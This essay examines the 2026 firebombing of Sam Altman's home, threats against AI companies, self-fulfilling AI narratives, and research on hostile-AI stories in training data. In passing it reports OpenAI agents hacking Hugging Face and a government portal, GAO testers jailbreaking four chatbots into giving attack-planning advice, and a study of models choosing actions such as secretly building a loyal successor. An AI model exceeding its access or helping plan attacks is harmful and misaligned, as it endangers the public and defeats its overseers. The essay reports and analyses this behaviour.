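His time in Redding makes the week harder to interpret, because the authorities have not said what he did there. Police were also looking for a young woman who had phoned the hotel on 8 April to request a late checkout for him, and they suspected she might be a co-conspirator. She may have had nothing to do with the attack. If she did help him, the plan already involved two people and would be even harder to attribute to a two-day-old article.

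The affidavit mentions no article, and the parts of the document it describes are about extinction. If a profile about Altman's honesty had inspired the attack, one might expect the letter addressed to him to accuse him of lying. However, the affidavit quotes only one sentence of that letter.

Altman's suggestion could still be partly right. The document lists many executives, and the profile might have led Moreno-Gama to start with Altman, but Altman's fame and the location of his home explain the choice just as well. FBI agents spent several hours at Moreno-Gama's home in Texas on 13 April. If they found a draft of the document from before 6 April, it would show whether he had already singled Altman out.

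Without such evidence, the only link between the two events is that they happened in the same week. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because journalists criticise Altman so often. If a major outlet published a harsh article about him one week in four (an invented figure), an attack at a random time would have a one in four chance of falling in such a week. A profile this prominent is much rarer, so the coincidence is more striking than in that example, but the hotel records and the January interview are stronger evidence.

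Altman might reply that the article made his life more dangerous whether or not this attacker read it. That is possible, but if the claim doesn't depend on the attacker having read the article, the attack isn't evidence for it.

The known facts fit Sriram Krishnan's complaint about "doomers" considerably better. Moreno-Gama said that Yudkowsky and others had persuaded him, so their arguments were part of his beliefs. Of the connections in the table of ideas above, this is the weakest basis for assigning blame. Krishnan's complaint depends on the stronger claim that such warnings make violence more likely in general.

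### Whether apocalyptic warnings raise the risk

Abrams (2026) argues in *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence* that people who think the end is near tolerate more risk and become more willing to support or commit extreme acts to prevent it. Ordinary moral rules can seem not to apply when everything is at stake. She notes that industry leaders have often led the way in describing AI in apocalyptic terms, citing Altman, Musk and Anthropic among others. She wants them to be open about risks but avoid "doomerism", and to base what they say on facts instead of fear.

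If someone is certain that a company will kill eight billion people, and that killing one executive would stop it, then by the reasoning she describes, the killing seems to save far more lives than it takes. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who writes a newsletter critical of AI panic, similarly told Goldman that young, anxious followers looking for purpose can become radicalised without anyone calling for violence.

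But the arithmetic depends on believing that violence would work, as well as on believing in extinction. In January Moreno-Gama believed in extinction but told Mills he didn't think violence would work. If he was being honest, fear of extinction had not been enough to make him favour violence, and something changed by April. It could have been his health, a loss of faith in peaceful campaigning, or a growing sense of urgency. If he was hiding his intentions, which his "no comment" makes plausible, he may have held both beliefs all along. Abrams quotes his belief in extinction from this interview but doesn't mention that he dismissed killing Altman as pointless.

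Most of her other evidence is about violent people with apocalyptic beliefs. She cites the Islamic State, white supremacists who want to hasten society's collapse, and Theodore Kaczynski, who spent nearly 20 years bombing people he associated with modern technology. She also mentions the Zizians, a cult-like group linked to six deaths, although the dead include a landlord and a border agent rather than people who build AI. Kaczynski's manifesto was mainly about how industrial society robs people of freedom and dignity, so it is a poor example of fear of extinction.

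To show that apocalyptic belief raises the risk of violence, she would also need to count the believers who stay peaceful. By her own figure, nearly 40% of Americans thought in 2022 that they were living in the end times, which would be around 100 million adults. Jehovah's Witnesses have expected the end of the present world for well over a century, and they refuse to serve in armies. The Islamic State combined its prophecies with commanders, weapons and orders to kill, so its violence doesn't show what effect the prophecies would have had alone.

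None of this refutes Abrams, because a belief can multiply a tiny risk of violence by ten and still leave almost every believer harmless. Kalmoe's experiments make it plausible that a text could raise the risk in a small aggressive minority, but nobody has measured how much warnings about AI raise it, if they do at all. Abrams's claim that the danger exists is better supported than her implication that calmer language would noticeably reduce it.

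Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, told Goldman that the Luddites, 19th-century English textile workers who smashed machines, turned to violence after nobody listened to their concerns. On this view, treating worried people as extremists could add to the danger. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, similarly argued that nonviolent organising matters more after the attack, because it gives people "something other than violence to do".

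Moreno-Gama's history only partly supports her view. He had peaceful groups to join and still allegedly became violent. Stop AI was right to forbid talk of violence, but he then stopped posting there and so lost contact with people who might have argued him out of violence.

### The case for giving a true warning anyway

A true and useful warning remains true and useful even if one person responds to it with a crime. Suppose an engineer discovers that a dam above a town is likely to fail. She tells the residents, and one of them shoots at the dam's owner. She was still right to tell them, because thousands of people needed to know and the gunman could have moved away or gone to court.

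PauseAI's *Respectful dialogue will create the conditions for an AI pause* holds that the catastrophic risks of AI are real, that violence is morally wrong, and that these views don't conflict. It also notes that current and former employees of the leading AI companies have voiced the same fears, so it would be odd to demand silence only from protesters.

The engineer's defence covers only what the residents needed to know. If she had said the crack was twice its real size to get their attention, or printed the owner's home address, the fact that the dam was unsafe would not excuse her. Much of Abrams's advice is compatible with applying the same limit to warnings about AI. Someone warning of extinction can say how likely they think it is and why, name the decisions that worry them, and tell readers what they can lawfully do. They can also explain why attacking an executive would be wrong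 and would not stop other people from building the technology.

Yudkowsky is the hardest case because he wrote in a 2023 essay for *Time* that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. He was proposing that states enforce an international agreement, and he strongly condemned the attack on Altman's home. The essay was not incitement under *Brandenburg*, because he asked governments to act under rules that did not yet exist. A reader could still conclude that AI is dangerous enough to justify force and ignore the part about governments. Yudkowsky could reasonably answer that people often discuss military force against nuclear programmes without anyone accusing them of encouraging arson.

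Abrams's contrast between facts and fear doesn't resolve the dispute, which is about what the facts are. She can fairly ask an executive not to exaggerate a risk that he privately considers small. But Yudkowsky and Soares believe the claim in their book's title, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Asking them to sound less certain would mean asking them to misrepresent their beliefs.

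## Threats to AI developers and how companies have responded

Of the best-documented attacks and threats of 2026, only the firebombing of Sam Altman's home had fear of human extinction as its stated motive. One of the others was about a data centre, another was about a refund, and a third was about work that a man said somebody had stolen from him. Warnings about superhuman AI therefore explain little of the other hostility police have dealt with.

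### Incidents other than the firebombing

| Date | Target | Stated motive | Legal outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Dario Amodei, in messages to Claude | None, and the user later said he wasn't serious | No arrest or charge |
| 6 April 2026 | Home of an Indianapolis councillor | A note reading "No data centers" | No arrest on record by late October |
| 12 April 2026 | Street outside Altman's home | None, and OpenAI called it unrelated to him | Police booked two people for negligent discharge of a firearm |
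| 15 April 2026 | An Anthropic executive | The man said he had come to give a warning | No arrest |
| April 2026 | Children of Anthropic employees | Alleged theft of the man's work | Police classed it as a terroristic threat but arrested nobody |
| June 2026 | Anthropic's office | A refund | Anthropic reported the man to police |

The attack on the councillor, Ron Gibson, was the most violent of these. At about 12:45 a.m., someone fired about 13 shots at his front door while he and his eight-year-old son were at home. Wu reported in *Shots fired at home of Indiana politician* that bullets landed a few steps from the table where the boy plays. Gibson said there were 15 or more shots, according to WIBC's *Councilman Speaks After Shots Are Fired at His Home*.

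Five days earlier, a city commission had voted 6–2 to rezone land in Gibson's district for a $500 million data centre. He spoke in favour of it at the meeting, and some of the audience shouted "Lies". Residents of the neighbourhood, Martindale-Brightwood, had been protesting for months. Earlier industry, including a lead facility, had polluted the area, and local organisers feared that the data centre would set it back again.

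The note fits that dispute, but nobody has established who wrote it. Exame (2026), a Brazilian magazine, reported in late October that the attacker was still unidentified. Abrams (2026) went beyond the evidence in *To Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence, Strengthen Democracy*, writing that "a man" fired the shots and implying that he was one of Gibson's constituents. Broadband Breakfast's *Political Battle Over Data Centers Turns Violent in Indianapolis* (2026) counted Gibson among those who voted for the rezoning, which seems to be a mistake, since the commission voted and Gibson sits on the council.

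The gunfire near Altman's home, two days after the firebombing, probably had nothing to do with AI. A car stopped outside the property at about 1:40 a.m. and a passenger appeared to fire one round, according to a San Francisco Standard report summarised by The Next Web (2026). Police arrested two people in their twenties and seized three guns. The charge was negligent discharge, which means firing a gun carelessly, not attacking someone. OpenAI said there was no sign that anybody had targeted the house. This is fairly good evidence, because the company had good reason to take a second attack on its chief executive seriously.

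Some news coverage still described the incident as an attack. Shapiro (2026), in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home struck by gunfire*, noted that it was unclear whether the suspects had targeted the house deliberately. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After attacks on Sam Altman’s home, experts see parallels*, included the same caveat, but also wrote that the home had been attacked "twice in three days" and treated this as part of an escalating pattern. Readers who saw only the headline, which refers to "attacks", would have missed the caveat.

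Police records describe three incidents at Anthropic, according to The Wall Street Journal's *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives*, published in July. On 15 April a man slipped into the lobby behind an employee and showed a guard an envelope with an executive's name on it. He told the guard that the executive was "going to be killed" and that he needed to warn someone. His statement could have been a veiled threat, a delusion or a sincere tip. The incident ended without violence.

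The same month, a man who had applied for a job at Anthropic under a false name allegedly threatened online to skin employees' children. He said he had no real wish to hurt anyone. In June an Oklahoma man who couldn't find a real person to contact about a refund wrote that he would bring his pistol to the office to discuss his money. He would presumably have had the same customer service complaint about any company that was as hard to reach.

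### How fast the threats are growing

Liferaft, a company that scans social media and the dark web for large corporations, told the Journal that digital threats against AI chiefs and data centres grew sevenfold between late February and May, then fell somewhat in June. The Journal gave no totals, and a rise from 10 threats to 70 would be much less alarming than one from 1,000 to 7,000. Because Liferaft sells this monitoring, it has a reason to publicise a steep rise, though its count may still be accurate.

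Many of the threats may have been against buildings. The Soufan Center's *Violent Threats and Data Center Resistance Accelerate* (2026) surveyed online posts and found that the most common threat was to sabotage data centres. It described violent comments as few but increasing, and attributed opposition mainly to economic, environmental and quality-of-life concerns. Some people posted in support of the man who allegedly firebombed Altman's home, but far fewer than had praised the killing of UnitedHealthcare's chief executive.

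Il Post's *Le minacce contro le aziende di AI sono in aumento* (2026) retold the Journal's story for Italian readers. It repeated the sevenfold rise but left out the fall in June, and it referred to several job applicants making threats where the Journal had reported only one. Both changes are small, but they make the danger look greater than it did in the original report.

### Whether this amounts to terrorism

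On 22 October, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, published *Will AI Concerns Become a New Source of Terrorism?* (McCabe, 2026), which examined the record of violence against AI and how terrorist causes have emerged in the past. According to Exame, the study found that opposition to AI could become a motive for terrorism in the United States, but it found no coordinated campaign, and no attack had killed anyone.

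CSIS defines terrorism as violence by people outside government who intend to kill and to advance a political goal by intimidating a wider audience. McCabe thinks the attacks on Gibson's and Altman's homes both meet this definition. Nobody knows who attacked Gibson's home, so the attacker's intent has to be inferred. Firing 13 rounds into an occupied house at night is consistent with intending to kill, but also with intending only to terrify.

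McCabe found no link between the two attackers, no organisation directing them and no sign of lone attackers inspiring one another. The first attack is also unlikely to have inspired the second, since Moreno-Gama checked into his San Francisco hotel on the day of the Indianapolis shooting.

The study also covers vandalism. By early September, people had destroyed more than 240 cameras made by Flock Safety, which use AI to read number plates. It is doubtful whether this counts as violence against AI, because the vandals may object to police surveillance and have no opinion about chatbots. White supremacists in Michigan and Texas have attached antisemitic messages to the campaign against data centres, which suggests that extremists are using a popular cause to spread their own views.

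Past protest movements have differed in whether they turned to violence. The African National Congress created an armed wing in 1961 because its members concluded that peaceful politics had become impossible after South African police shot protesters at Sharpeville and the government banned the organisation. Opponents of nuclear power and weapons during the Cold War remained mostly peaceful, though some destroyed property. McCabe therefore gives particular weight to whether opponents of AI come to believe that protests and elections can't stop it. Other warning signs would be coordination, attackers copying one another's methods, and open support for violence in organised groups.

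Abrams is more alarmed and writes that violence of this kind is accelerating. Her newest example is a plot to attack a martial arts event at the White House with explosive drones, which the FBI said in June it had disrupted. Its connection to AI is weak, because it rests on one affidavit's allegation that a suspect had been in touch with a group whose many grievances included data centres using up local water. The two main cases in the CSIS report, published six months after April, were still the ones from April, so the record of actual attacks doesn't yet show acceleration.

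Yannick Veilleux-Lepage, a scholar of political violence, argued in *Beyond Misuse* that as executives and other famous targets tighten their security, angry people may turn to local officials, who have no guards and whose decisions allow AI facilities to be built nearby. The Soufan Center, which summarised his argument, found some of the most threatening language in disputes over local planning. The shooting at Gibson's home shows how exposed a councillor is, though it came before the firebombing and so can't be a result of the security that followed.

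### Guards and logos

Technology companies were spending more on protecting executives well before anyone attacked Altman's home. The Journal cited figures from the research firm Equilar showing that 38.1% of technology companies in the S&P 500 disclosed such spending in 2025, up from 26.8% in 2021. Palantir's spending rose 150% in a year to nearly $3 million. Oracle's rose from $3 million to $5.6 million, most of it for security at the homes of its founder, Larry Ellison. Salesforce's rose by about $1 million to $4 million.

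These figures are all for 2025, so neither the firebombing nor *The New Yorker*'s profile can have caused the increases. The killing of UnitedHealthcare's chief executive in December 2024 is a likelier cause, and it had nothing to do with AI. None of the three companies is known mainly for building advanced models, either. Il Post's subheading may well be right that OpenAI, Anthropic and others are spending millions to protect their executives, but the Journal's article gave no spending figures for OpenAI or Anthropic.

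There is some evidence of a change since then. Dakota Dominguez of JPT Security, a Silicon Valley firm, told the Journal that technology companies increasingly request armed guards because of the backlash. Executives tend to prefer slender guards who don't attract attention. Corgi, a little-known company that sells insurance to AI companies, runs a café in San Francisco where passers-by stop every day to shout or curse, sometimes about rents and water. Its chief executive hired extra security after someone vandalised the company's shuttle bus.

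Anthropic has had round-the-clock security since 2024. One of its security employees wrote online that in 2025 his job was to protect Amodei, and that it soon grew to cover the founders, other senior executives and their families around the world. Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, reported in November that AI developers were also recruiting from American intelligence agencies to keep out foreign spies. A larger security department therefore does not by itself show that a company fears the public.

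The main change for ordinary employees is advice about clothing. Nabih Numair, who has long worked in security in Silicon Valley, said AI companies increasingly discourage staff from wearing company logos, especially in unfamiliar areas. The advice is easy to follow and sensible even if the chance of an attack is tiny, so it is weak evidence of how likely the companies think an attack is.

### Anthropic's monitoring of threats and protests

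Anthropic told the Journal that it tracks worrying behaviour through a "person-of-interest process" so that it can notice early when someone is becoming more dangerous. A spokesman said the company was already tracking several of the people it later reported to police. This suggests that the process picks out some of the right people, but judging how well it works would also require knowing how many harmless people Anthropic tracks.

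Boguslaw reported in The American Prospect that Anthropic had advertised for an intelligence specialist, offering between $180,000 and $230,000, to investigate threats including terrorism, crime and "activism". Boguslaw also cited a podcast recorded in 2025 in which Keon Ellison, a security manager at Anthropic, described using alerts from a company called Samdesk. An executive was visiting a big city when Samdesk gave about an hour's warning that a protest would start earlier than planned. Anthropic's team changed the executive's route and used a service entrance at the hotel.

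Boguslaw's evidence is too narrow to support his description of all this as a system to keep tabs on activists who oppose the rapid development of AI. The remarks he quotes from Ellison don't establish that the protest was about AI, and an executive can avoid a crowd without anyone recording who is in it. The advertisement is more troubling because it lists a lawful activity alongside terrorism. Anthropic could have sought someone to investigate violence at protests, which would have met its stated need without treating politics as a threat.

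Boguslaw also calls the company's approach "pre-crime", a term from science fiction for punishing people before they commit an offence. Anthropic's security programme manager had spoken of moving from reactive work to "proactive and predictive and preventative threat engagement". This approach doesn't involve punishment, though the company sometimes calls the police before anyone has committed violence. Common Dreams, retelling the investigation, applied the term to the advertised job, as if the person hired would do pre-crime work.

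The strongest criticism concerns a private conversation. In 2025 a man told Claude that he had bought a rifle and had Amodei "in his sights". According to San Francisco Standard reporting relayed by Boguslaw and Common Dreams, Anthropic told San Francisco police that the man was going to kill everyone at the company, but refused to show them the messages, citing its own policy. Police didn't arrest him, and he told the newspaper that he had been messing about.

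A company that ignored such a message would look reckless if the man then attacked someone. But once Anthropic decided to report him, it should have given police the relevant messages. Withholding them protected some of his privacy, but officers then had to rely on a summary from the company whose staff were the supposed victims to judge whether he was joking.

Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, had some sympathy for Anthropic because a company that stays silent could face heavy liability after a crime. He also expects that as AI companies become "more hated", they will feel more pressure to report people who shouldn't be investigated.

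An example with invented numbers shows why it is hard to screen for attackers without flagging many harmless people. Suppose that 100,000 people post angry messages about an AI company and ten of them would actually attack someone. A very good screening method catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags only 1% of the others. It produces about 1,009 names, of which about 1,000 belong to people who would not attack anyone. Rereading their public posts would do little harm, but if the company sent all the names to the police, almost everyone the police visited would be harmless.

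Government agencies also have to distinguish threats from protest, and they have far greater powers than companies. Tom's Hardware's *Leaks reveal US authorities concerned about the rise of ‘anti-tech extremists’* summarised documents obtained by WIRED in which federal and local agencies discuss "anti-tech extremism". One New York office warned that protests about AI could turn into unrest and extremist violence. Spencer Reynolds, a lawyer at the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, said agencies have long treated protest or strong opinions as a first step towards violence, and that reports of suspicious activity often describe innocent behaviour.

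Abrams wants the authorities to look for signs of violent intent and to respond to the public's legitimate concerns. According to Exame, McCabe similarly advises protecting vulnerable people and buildings, keeping political channels open, and not treating peaceful opposition as a sign of radicalisation.

### Effects on staff

There is little evidence on how threats affect morale and recruitment. Neither the Journal nor Boguslaw describes anyone leaving an AI company, or turning down a job at one, because of threats. Amodei has said that some recruits chose Anthropic for its responsible practices, which suggests that concern about AI may even help the company hire, though he has an interest in saying so.

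The employees whose resignations made news left because they were worried about what their companies were building, not because of public hostility. The Associated Press's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns With Warning About the Dangers of AI Development* (2026) placed Jacob Coxon's departure among several at Anthropic and OpenAI that were linked to safety concerns.

Threats may have made some executives quieter. The Journal reported that some technology leaders avoid the subject of AI so as not to draw attention. Their employees seem to have become more outspoken. Many signed July's open letter on pacing development, three months after the firebombing. As thezvi observed, companies discourage staff from talking about extinction, but they had commercial and legal reasons to do so long before the attack.

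Security guards who patrol the OpenAI and Anthropic campuses voted to authorise a strike over pay, and Anthropic emailed its staff advising them to work from home. David Huerta, the president of the guards' union, asked who could survive in San Francisco on $22 an hour. Although this disruption was not a response to threats, it apparently kept more employees out of the office than any threat had.

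### Data centres

Opponents of data centres have had far more effect on the industry than people who threaten its executives. By early April, more than a dozen projects in Indiana had lost their rezoning petitions after local resistance, according to a campaigner quoted by Broadband Breakfast. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that residents of a town of 12,000 near St. Louis voted out every incumbent on the council after it approved a data centre. On the day of the Indianapolis shooting, Maine's House of Representatives passed a bill that would block most data centres in the state until November 2027 if it became law.

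Material grievances best explain these defeats, since residents mostly complain about electricity bills, water, noise and pollution. The April attacks cannot have caused the earlier defeats, which happened before them. In Indianapolis, the commission approved the project before the shooting.

Stories still matter here because many opponents don't yet live near a data centre. The Soufan Center describes a contagion effect in which communities oppose planned data centres after seeing news reports and personal accounts from places that already have one. It cited research that found hundreds of local opposition groups across 42 states by the end of 2025. Some of the opponents' fears may prove exaggerated. Metrobloks, the company behind the Indianapolis project, said it had studied the noise and planned for the soil, and that the project would bring jobs and tax revenue. But if a resident reads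 that bills rose in the next county, that is relevant to her own bills, and she can ask the developer about it at a public meeting.

### What companies now tell the public

The Journal reported that during the spring and early summer, industry leaders who had made dire forecasts about jobs began to talk more about AI's benefits. Il Post also wrote that chief executives had only recently started to play down the dangers and reassure people.

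Public fear of unemployment best explains this change. Alex Karp, Palantir's chief executive, said at a conference on AI and labour that people who hear that their job is going to disappear "go for the pitchfork". He also said he would tell his peers that none of them would make any money "when the country blows up". He is worried about profits as well as violence, and an unpopular industry has a reason to change its message even if nobody threatens it.

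Job losses also contribute to the fear. Bonnie Kate Wolf, a 34-year-old designer, lost her job at Pinterest as the company adopted AI. Before losing access to her accounts, she told colleagues on an office channel to resist, and hundreds responded with hearts and raised fists. A more cheerful forecast from a chief executive would not help her, but it might help someone who still has a job and has heard that using AI means training a replacement. Daniel Green, a consultant in Kansas City, said many people have come to believe this from executives' own rhetoric.

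Amodei doubts that warnings are the main problem. He wrote on X that the public's negative view of AI is "fundamentally a crisis of trust" and that ordinary people suspect companies and governments of finding new ways to cheat them. Gallup's finding that few Americans trust businesses to use AI responsibly is consistent with his view. But distrust and warnings can reinforce each other, because a forecast of mass unemployment is more frightening when it comes from people who seem likely to profit from it. If he is right, switching from dire forecasts to optimistic ones could increase distrust, since people may wonder which forecast the executives believe.

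### Calls to slow down and new laws

The calls to slow AI development in September 2026 are hard to explain as a response to threats. Executives who wanted to calm an angry public had already started to sound more optimistic. Amodei and others instead told the public that the technology was moving dangerously fast.

The hacking of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents is a better explanation, because it was close to the kind of evidence that Amodei had said would change his mind. In September it also emerged that an OpenAI agent had gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal for national health insurance statistics, as Vesti.bg's *Тревога в САЩ* recounts. Public alarm after Coxon's resignation probably affected when the executives spoke and how many people listened, but without the incidents the executives would have had much less evidence to cite.

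When Senator Maggie Hassan becomes chair of the Senate's homeland security committee in January, she plans to pursue a bill that also responds to a real safety finding. At her request, the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, had four undercover staff pose as would-be terrorists to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. They got around the safeguards of all four chatbots within about 12 hours and obtained detailed advice on planning an attack, she said in NHPR's *Hassan says AI regulation, investigating tech outages will be top priorities* (2026). She wants to stop companies from releasing new models until they prove they have safeguards against this.

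According to Vesti.bg, the companies replied that the tests were done in the spring on older versions and that they had since strengthened their protections. Investigators could check that by repeating the tests. Politicians already worried about AI may be more likely to order such a study, but the safeguards' failure did not depend on anyone's fear.

Fear better explains some of the pressure on Congress in December, after a nationwide halt to flights and outages at banks and Microsoft. In MeriTalk's *As AI Cyber Threat Increases, Congress May Act*, Moira Bergin, who works for Democrats on a House cybersecurity subcommittee, called the public "hyper aware" of the changing threat from AI and said members felt pressure to respond "whatever the cause". On the day she spoke, the transportation secretary told a Senate hearing that a badly configured router had caused the halt to flights. Passengers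 who slept in airports that weekend had good reason to complain, but the halt wasn't evidence about AI.

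## Stories that help bring about what they predict

A self-fulfilling prophecy is a prediction that helps cause what it predicts, because people or systems respond to it. The sociologist Merton (1948) explained the idea in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* with an imaginary bank. The bank is sound, but a rumour spreads that it is about to fail. Depositors queue to withdraw their money, and others see the queue and join it. The bank has lent out most of its deposits, so it runs out of cash, and whoever started the rumour can claim to have been right.

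Merton used the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" only for beliefs that are false at the start. Stories about AI often exaggerate something real, so a broader definition suits them better. Merton called the opposite, a prediction that prevents what it predicts, a "suicidal prophecy". If a radio station warns of a traffic jam and enough drivers take another road, there is no jam, and the warning can look like a false alarm even though it worked.

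To judge whether a story helped cause an outcome, we have to ask whether the outcome would have been less likely if nobody had told it. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (Biggs, 2011) makes a similar comparison. If a bank was already insolvent, the depositors who panicked were right, and it would have failed anyway. Research on American banks suggests that runs forced some sound ones to suspend withdrawals. But Biggs found little evidence that runs often made solvent banks fail, so the standard example, Merton's parable of a run that ruins a solvent bank, seems to have been uncommon in practice.

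### The Citrini scenario and the fall in share prices

On Sunday 22 February 2026 the finance newsletter Citrini Research published *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, an essay in the form of a memo from June 2028. In the memo, companies replace office workers with AI, those workers spend less, and companies that lose sales because of this replace still more workers. Unemployment reaches 10.2%, and the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, falls 38% from a peak in October 2026. The preface called this "a scenario, not a prediction".

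The next day the S&P 500 fell 1% and the Dow Jones index 1.7%, according to City AM's *Citrini Research report rattles markets as AI fears deepen tech sell-off*. Journalists disagreed about the cause. The market columnist DePorre (2026) called the essay the main reason for the selling. Semafor's *Viral AI thought experiment drives tech sell-off* (2026) also blamed the essay but mentioned tariff uncertainty. An Associated Press report carried by PBS (2026) put tariffs first, because President Trump had said on Saturday he would raise a new global tariff from 10% to 15%.

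The best evidence for an effect is that shares in the companies Citrini named fell. The television station KQ2 reported drops of 7.2% for American Express, 6.6% for DoorDash and 8.9% for the private equity firm KKR. A tariff on imports seems unlikely to hurt a credit card company so much more than the average business.

But investors had been selling companies like these before the essay came out. On 12 February the S&P 500 fell 1.6%, more than it did after the essay, as investors sold shares in companies they expected AI to hurt, according to Fortune (2026). AppLovin, a software company, lost nearly a fifth of its value that day despite reporting higher profits than analysts had expected. Matt Shumer's viral essay also appeared that month, so a frightening story may have contributed to these losses too.

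IBM's shares fell about 13% the day after the essay came out, more than those of American Express, DoorDash or KKR. IBM's fall also had a more obvious explanation, because Anthropic announced that day that its product Claude could help modernise programs in COBOL, an old language that many banks run on IBM machines.

The tariff announcement, the essay and the COBOL announcement all came between Friday's close and Monday's close, so daily prices can't separate their effects. FXStreet's *The Citrini report* offers another explanation, that investors had crowded into AI shares at high prices and were ready to sell on any believable bad news. If so, something else would probably have set off a similar fall before long, and the essay mainly affected the timing. Researchers could learn more by comparing the companies Citrini named with similar ones it left out.

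The essay probably pushed down the shares of the companies it named, at least for a day, but that is very different from causing the crisis it described. At the end of that week, Fortune wrote that viral doomsday essays "seemed to become reality". Yet Axios reported that unemployment was 4.3% in May, the same as in the latest figures when the essay came out. By June, Citrini itself was optimistic about American shares in its *Macro Memo* (2026).

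On 30 October the Dow closed at 51,795, higher than before the essay, according to figures in 24/7 Wall St.'s *AI stocks just logged their 7th-worst two-year selloff* (2026). AI shares had set a record on 6 October and then dropped sharply, which resembles the scenario's October peak. The essay, a newsletter from February, is unlikely to have caused a fall eight months later, though someone who remembers it may take the fall as confirmation.

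The scenario runs until 2028, and lenders' belief in it could still help bring it about. If banks and investment funds came to believe that AI would ruin software companies, they would charge those companies more to borrow, and some of the companies would cut staff or fail sooner as a result. Months of expensive credit could cause far more of these job cuts and failures than one bad day for shares.

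Alap Shah, who wrote the essay with Citrini, seems to have wanted to help prevent the crisis it described. Two days after it appeared, he called for a tax on gains from AI to cushion job losses, according to Bloomberg's *Citrini Report Author Maps Out Playbook for Dealing With AI* (2026). If governments introduced such a tax and the crisis never came, critics could say he had been wrong from the start.

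Other people can also weaken a story's effect by disputing it. Within four days, the trading firm Citadel Securities had published a rebuttal. *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026) described it as blaming the alarm on ignorance of economics. Biggs describes an experiment in which a music website showed its users false popularity rankings. Downloads shifted towards the songs users wrongly thought were popular, but the very best songs gradually climbed back. Share prices may also recover gradually when a story has little truth behind it.

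### Talk of an AI race

The idea that countries and companies are racing to build AI could fulfil itself more easily, because it concerns what rivals will do. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) examines the risks of both the race narrative and an actual race, in particular that developers will cut corners on safety and governance and that conflict will become more likely.

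In an example with invented figures, two companies are each deciding whether to spend three more months testing a model. A company that tests while its rival doesn't will lose $10 billion in sales. Skipping the tests costs a company an expected $4 billion in accidents, whatever its rival does. Each company will skip them if it thinks the chance of its rival doing so is above 40%, because 40% of $10 billion is $4 billion. Both will test if they put that chance at 30%, but if a series of articles about a ruthless race persuades them that it is 50%, both will skip the tests, and the articles will turn out to be right.

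In the same example, rhetoric would have made no difference if each company already had good reason to put the chance at 80%, because both would have skipped the tests without reading anything. The dispute is therefore largely about how competitive AI development would be if people described it differently.

Much of the competition is real. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh themselves wrote that race rhetoric reflected real changes in strategy, since companies were competing for a limited number of researchers and China had announced ambitious national goals. *The Great AI Game*, from the Austrian foreign-policy institute oiip, disputes the idea of a race in its subtitle, but it also describes states and companies using many policies to keep their advantage.

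Investors also behave as though rivals matter. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) found strong market reactions to two Chinese models, DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3. Shares in Zhipu AI, another Chinese developer, fell 35.1% around the release of Kimi K3. Other news came out at the same time, so the model may not explain the whole fall. Still, a Chinese competitor seems to have hurt Zhipu, and the story of a race between two countries leaves out competition between Chinese companies.

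Prices moved mainly between four and seven days after DeepSeek released R1, once people had circulated analyses and usage figures. Investors were responding both to the product and to an account of what it meant, including claims about how efficiently DeepSeek had trained it, so it is difficult to say how they would have reacted to the product alone.

Some people who talk about an AI race have something to gain from doing so. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes technology companies promoting the idea of a race with China in newspaper advertisements, white papers and congressional hearings. The investor Marc Andreessen called Chinese dominance "the single greatest risk of AI" in an essay opposing safety regulation. Transformer's article shows that companies use the story to argue against rules that might slow them down, but it isn't independent support for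 Ó hÉigeartaigh's earlier argument because it draws on a paper he co-wrote.

Governments can help bring about an AI race by acting on stories that predict one. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme to develop human-level AI modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Chinese officials who read this would have more reason to speed up their own work, and American officials could then cite that work as proof that the commission was right. Merton described the same pattern in countries that arm themselves because they believe war is inevitable.

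Competition over AI would almost certainly exist without the rhetoric. But the rhetoric probably makes it harder for companies and governments to agree on limits, because each side constantly hears that the other will never keep to them. Nobody has measured how large this effect is.

Merton doubted that education alone could stop self-fulfilling prophecies. In the years around the 1929 crash, an average of 2,276 American banks suspended operations annually. In the 12 years after the government introduced deposit insurance and other banking laws, the average was 28. Insurance worked because depositors no longer had a reason to rush to withdraw their money, even if they believed a rumour that their bank was failing. Inspections that let each AI developer check that its rivals are still testing their models could work in a similar way, and Amodei's proposal to put independent evaluators inside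 companies is a step towards this.

### Stories about hostile AI as training data

A story about AI can also affect a model directly, because developers train models on text from the internet. Some researchers suspect that models trained on many stories of hostile AI become more likely to behave in hostile ways. A model could learn this pattern without believing the stories or fearing anything.

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word in a text. To do this well, it has to learn what different kinds of character usually do. Detectives question suspects, for example, and in many stories an AI that is about to lose power fights back. In post-training, the developer trains the model to play one character, a helpful AI assistant, and rewards it for behaving well. But post-training can't cover every situation. If the model meets one that looks nothing like its post-training but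 a lot like the opening of a science fiction story, it may continue the story, and if it controls an email account, it could do so by sending a real email.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this by training four versions of a model from scratch. Each had 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned), far fewer than the leading commercial models, and learned from about 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). One version learned from ordinary web text, and another from text with most discussion of AI removed. For the other two, the researchers added AI-written documents, about 1% of the total, that showed AI systems behaving badly (in one version) or well (in the other) when a lot was at stake.

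The researchers then gave the models 4,174 short scenarios, each with two possible actions. One action was misaligned, meaning it went against what the AI's developers or users wanted. For example, the AI could secretly make a successor loyal to it. The added documents covered situations like those in 2,671 scenarios but not the other 1,503. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before post-training.

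| Training text | Scenarios like those in the added documents | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
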